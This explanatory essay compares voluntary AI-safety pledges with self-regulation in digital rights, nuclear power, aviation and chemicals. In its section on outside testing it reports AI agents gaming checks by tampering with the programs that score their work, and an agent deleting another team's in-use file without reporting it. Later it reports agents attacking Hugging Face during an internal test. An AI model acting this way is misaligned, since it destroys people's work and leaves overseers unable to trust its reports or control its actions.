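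A shared reputation gives companies a reason both to make a pledge and to break it. Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would cost the five of them $10 billion in total, split equally. One of them can spend $30 million on a precaution that removes a 1% chance of causing such an accident. The precaution saves the five companies a combined $100 million on average, but only $20 million of that goes to the company that pays for it. If all five take the precaution, each spends $30 million and avoids $100 million in expected losses. But each would do better still by skipping the precaution while the other four took it.

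Bankruptcy further weakens a developer's self-interest in preventing accidents, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a $50 billion accident would destroy a developer, a $500 billion accident would cost its owners no more. Trout adds that many AI companies are start-ups with large losses, whose managers probably worry more about falling behind competitors than about a rare catastrophe. So a developer's exposure to losses makes its AI pledges stronger for ordinary accidents, but adds little protection against the worst ones.

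### What outsiders can test

An outsider can't see a secret order for someone's data, but anyone with an account can test a released AI model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or doing something they shouldn't.

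The testers put the agents through 25 scenarios and repeat each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams of programmers. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

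These scores are much harder to improve with paperwork than scores based on company documents. Publishing a better policy on cheating doesn't change a developer's score, and the developer can't easily train a model on the exact questions because Gray Swan keeps them private. The scores still call for some caution because Gray Swan also sells private tests to developers and is working with Nvidia on new benchmarks. However, it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It has also published very poor results for an Nvidia model on a different test, so it does not seem to favour Nvidia.

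In September 2026 xAI and Google promised controls to ensure that their models don't access technical systems in unintended ways. Neither company's score proves a breach, because much of what Gray Swan counts as cheating is not an intrusion and the companies have until the end of January to introduce minimum standards. But if xAI releases another model in March and it cheats just as often, critics will have good evidence that its controls over its models' behaviour are weak. GNI's critics have never been able to repeat a test like this on how a phone company handles police orders.

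The advantage disappears when a company uses a model only internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission to study what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had found in the evidence. OpenAI seems to have cooperated, but it chose the dates the investigation covered, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope.

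Outside testing therefore makes pledges about released models stronger than the digital-rights record suggests, but it does little to strengthen pledges about internal models. That gap could widen if companies hold back more models. When Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models in November, it protected the public from their possible misuse, but it also prevented outside testers such as Gray Swan from examining them.

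### A few companies at the frontier

Hundreds of telecoms operators receive police orders, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. The six companies that signed in September included most of the leading American developers. Managers from six companies can meet in one room, compare safeguards and notice which company is doing less than the others.

Having fewer companies also reduces the risk that one of them releases a dangerous model by honest mistake. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning people goes ahead with something the others consider too dangerous. If each of six developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance at least one releases it is about 26%. With thirty developers, it would be 79%.

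But one defection does more damage in AI than in digital rights. If an operator in Norway hands over its customers' records, customers of a more careful operator are still protected. If one developer releases a model that helps people make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that model, and the other five companies' filters make little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that let them loosen some safeguards when competitors are careless, so one defection could also lead to others. In addition, no Chinese developer signed the September accord.

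Peer pressure doesn't always serve the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies started to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. A group of AI developers might press a careless member to improve its security or to keep quiet.

Because so few companies are involved, AI pledges should be easier to agree on and monitor than digital-rights pledges, but also easier to wreck. The small number of companies helps most with dangers that each company can control by itself, such as its own agents escaping during tests. It probably weakens pledges on dangerous abilities that anyone can get from the least careful supplier.

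### Harm that nobody can undo

Companies and campaigners learned about digital rights largely from failures. GNI launched more than three years after Shi Tao's conviction, too late to help him, but its new procedures could still benefit other users. Each later scandal gave companies another chance to correct those procedures.

Chatham House (2026) finds that lasting rules rarely come from foresight alone. Governments agreed on international nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl and on new banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08. If AI follows this pattern, governments will adopt its strictest rules after its first disaster.

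Digital-rights pledges have worked mainly through the exposure of companies that break them, but exposure would come too late for some AI harms. A developer can't recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them, and nobody can recall a contagious virus. If a journalist proved a year later that the developer had skipped the relevant test, the exposure might well improve the next company's tests, but it would not stop an epidemic. This makes AI pledges weaker than the digital-rights record suggests.

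Smaller accidents offer some hope. Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, yet it changed how American operators ran their nuclear plants. The attack on Hugging Face may prove to be a similar warning. Chatham House also finds that governments respond best to a crisis when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring to build on. Even a weak pledge might be useful later if it leaves behind trained auditors and good records.

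### What worked for airlines and nuclear plants

The dangers of AI have led many researchers to study other hazardous industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that groups of companies in aviation and nuclear power have been key to improving safety, and that similar groups could reduce the risks of frontier AI. It draws four lessons from each industry. Five of its recommendations are for AI industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

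It makes sense to include regulators, since neither industry acted without them. Airlines work with the US Federal Aviation Administration through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and a shared system for analysing safety data, according to the FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout*. If several airlines report that pilots keep misreading the same approach to an airport, the regulator can act before there is a crash. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also describes how mandatory reporting of safety incidents supports this work. Airlines that share more than the law requires are therefore adding to a minimum that all their competitors must meet.

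American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and rates plants and relies mostly on peer pressure, but insurance adds financial pressure. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's policyholder-owned insurer, and INPO's inspection results affect the price. An operator with poor maintenance may therefore pay higher premiums long before an accident.

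Operators answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as well as the insurer, and the commission can take away their licences. Trout recounts that INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by passing damaging information to the commission. The operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety because, as Reddy explains, US law requires each of them to contribute if the costs of a major accident at any plant exceed that plant's private insurance.

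Nuclear operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, but it did not prevent the accident. Trout thinks a mutual insurer handles shared risks better than an ordinary one. But the accident, the inspections and the regulator all changed the industry at around the same time, so it is hard to know how much the insurer contributed.

Copying these schemes for AI would be difficult. Engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that people still disagree about what an AI evaluation should measure, and that the models change quickly. An AI inspector who returned after two years would find several new models, whereas a nuclear inspector can find the same reactor.

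### What failed in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much less to support it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that all its members had to adopt.

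Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The rules required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say how much. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or, in principle, by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had not done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

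King and Lenox could measure the results because federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, both before and after the programme began. About 130 of the companies belonged to it in 1990, and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some do far more harm per pound than others. One pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry, and combined the results for each company.

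King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster. In their main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the study is better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Members also polluted more than similar companies to begin with. King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, since it made careful and careless companies harder for outsiders to tell apart.

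The study has other limits. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and improvement sped up after 1990, mostly among non-members, perhaps because the programme drew attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Responsible Care also covered areas other than emissions, such as emergency planning, where members could have improved more.

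King and Lenox compare their result with the success of INPO, the nuclear industry's scheme. INPO involved fewer companies, and regulation had already reduced competition between them. It was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which they describe, in Joseph Rees's phrase, as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

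The table compares both schemes with GNI and the September 2026 AI accord.

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Responsible Care, 1990–96 | GNI | White House AI accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company? | INPO's inspectors | The company itself | An accredited assessor chosen by the company | An internal team and an auditor chosen by the company |
| What can happen if it does badly? | Dearer insurance, or the loss of its licence | Expulsion, though none had occurred | Special review or expulsion, though no failure is public | Nobody has said |
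| Do the others pay for its accident? | Yes, by law | Only through their shared reputation | Only through their shared reputation | Only through their shared reputation |

Like the nuclear scheme, the AI accord has few members, but in most other ways it looks more like Responsible Care. It does require outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in those years. But its members compete fiercely, and no insurer or licensing agency sees the auditors' reports. GNI falls somewhere between the nuclear scheme and Responsible Care, but no regulator backs it.

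Responsible Care later improved, but it lacked outside certification until 2002, about 13 years after it began. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme. Exposure worked in this case, but researchers needed ten years of emissions data that the law had forced companies to publish. Nobody has comparable data on what AI models do internally.

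Trout, borrowing from the nuclear industry, proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. Anthropic would then have to help pay for an accident at xAI, so it would have a good reason to demand an inspection of xAI's controls. The insurer would struggle to set a fair premium for a disaster that has never happened, and it couldn't cover the worst disasters. But even a rough premium would make a developer pay for carelessness before an accident, which none of the current pledges does.
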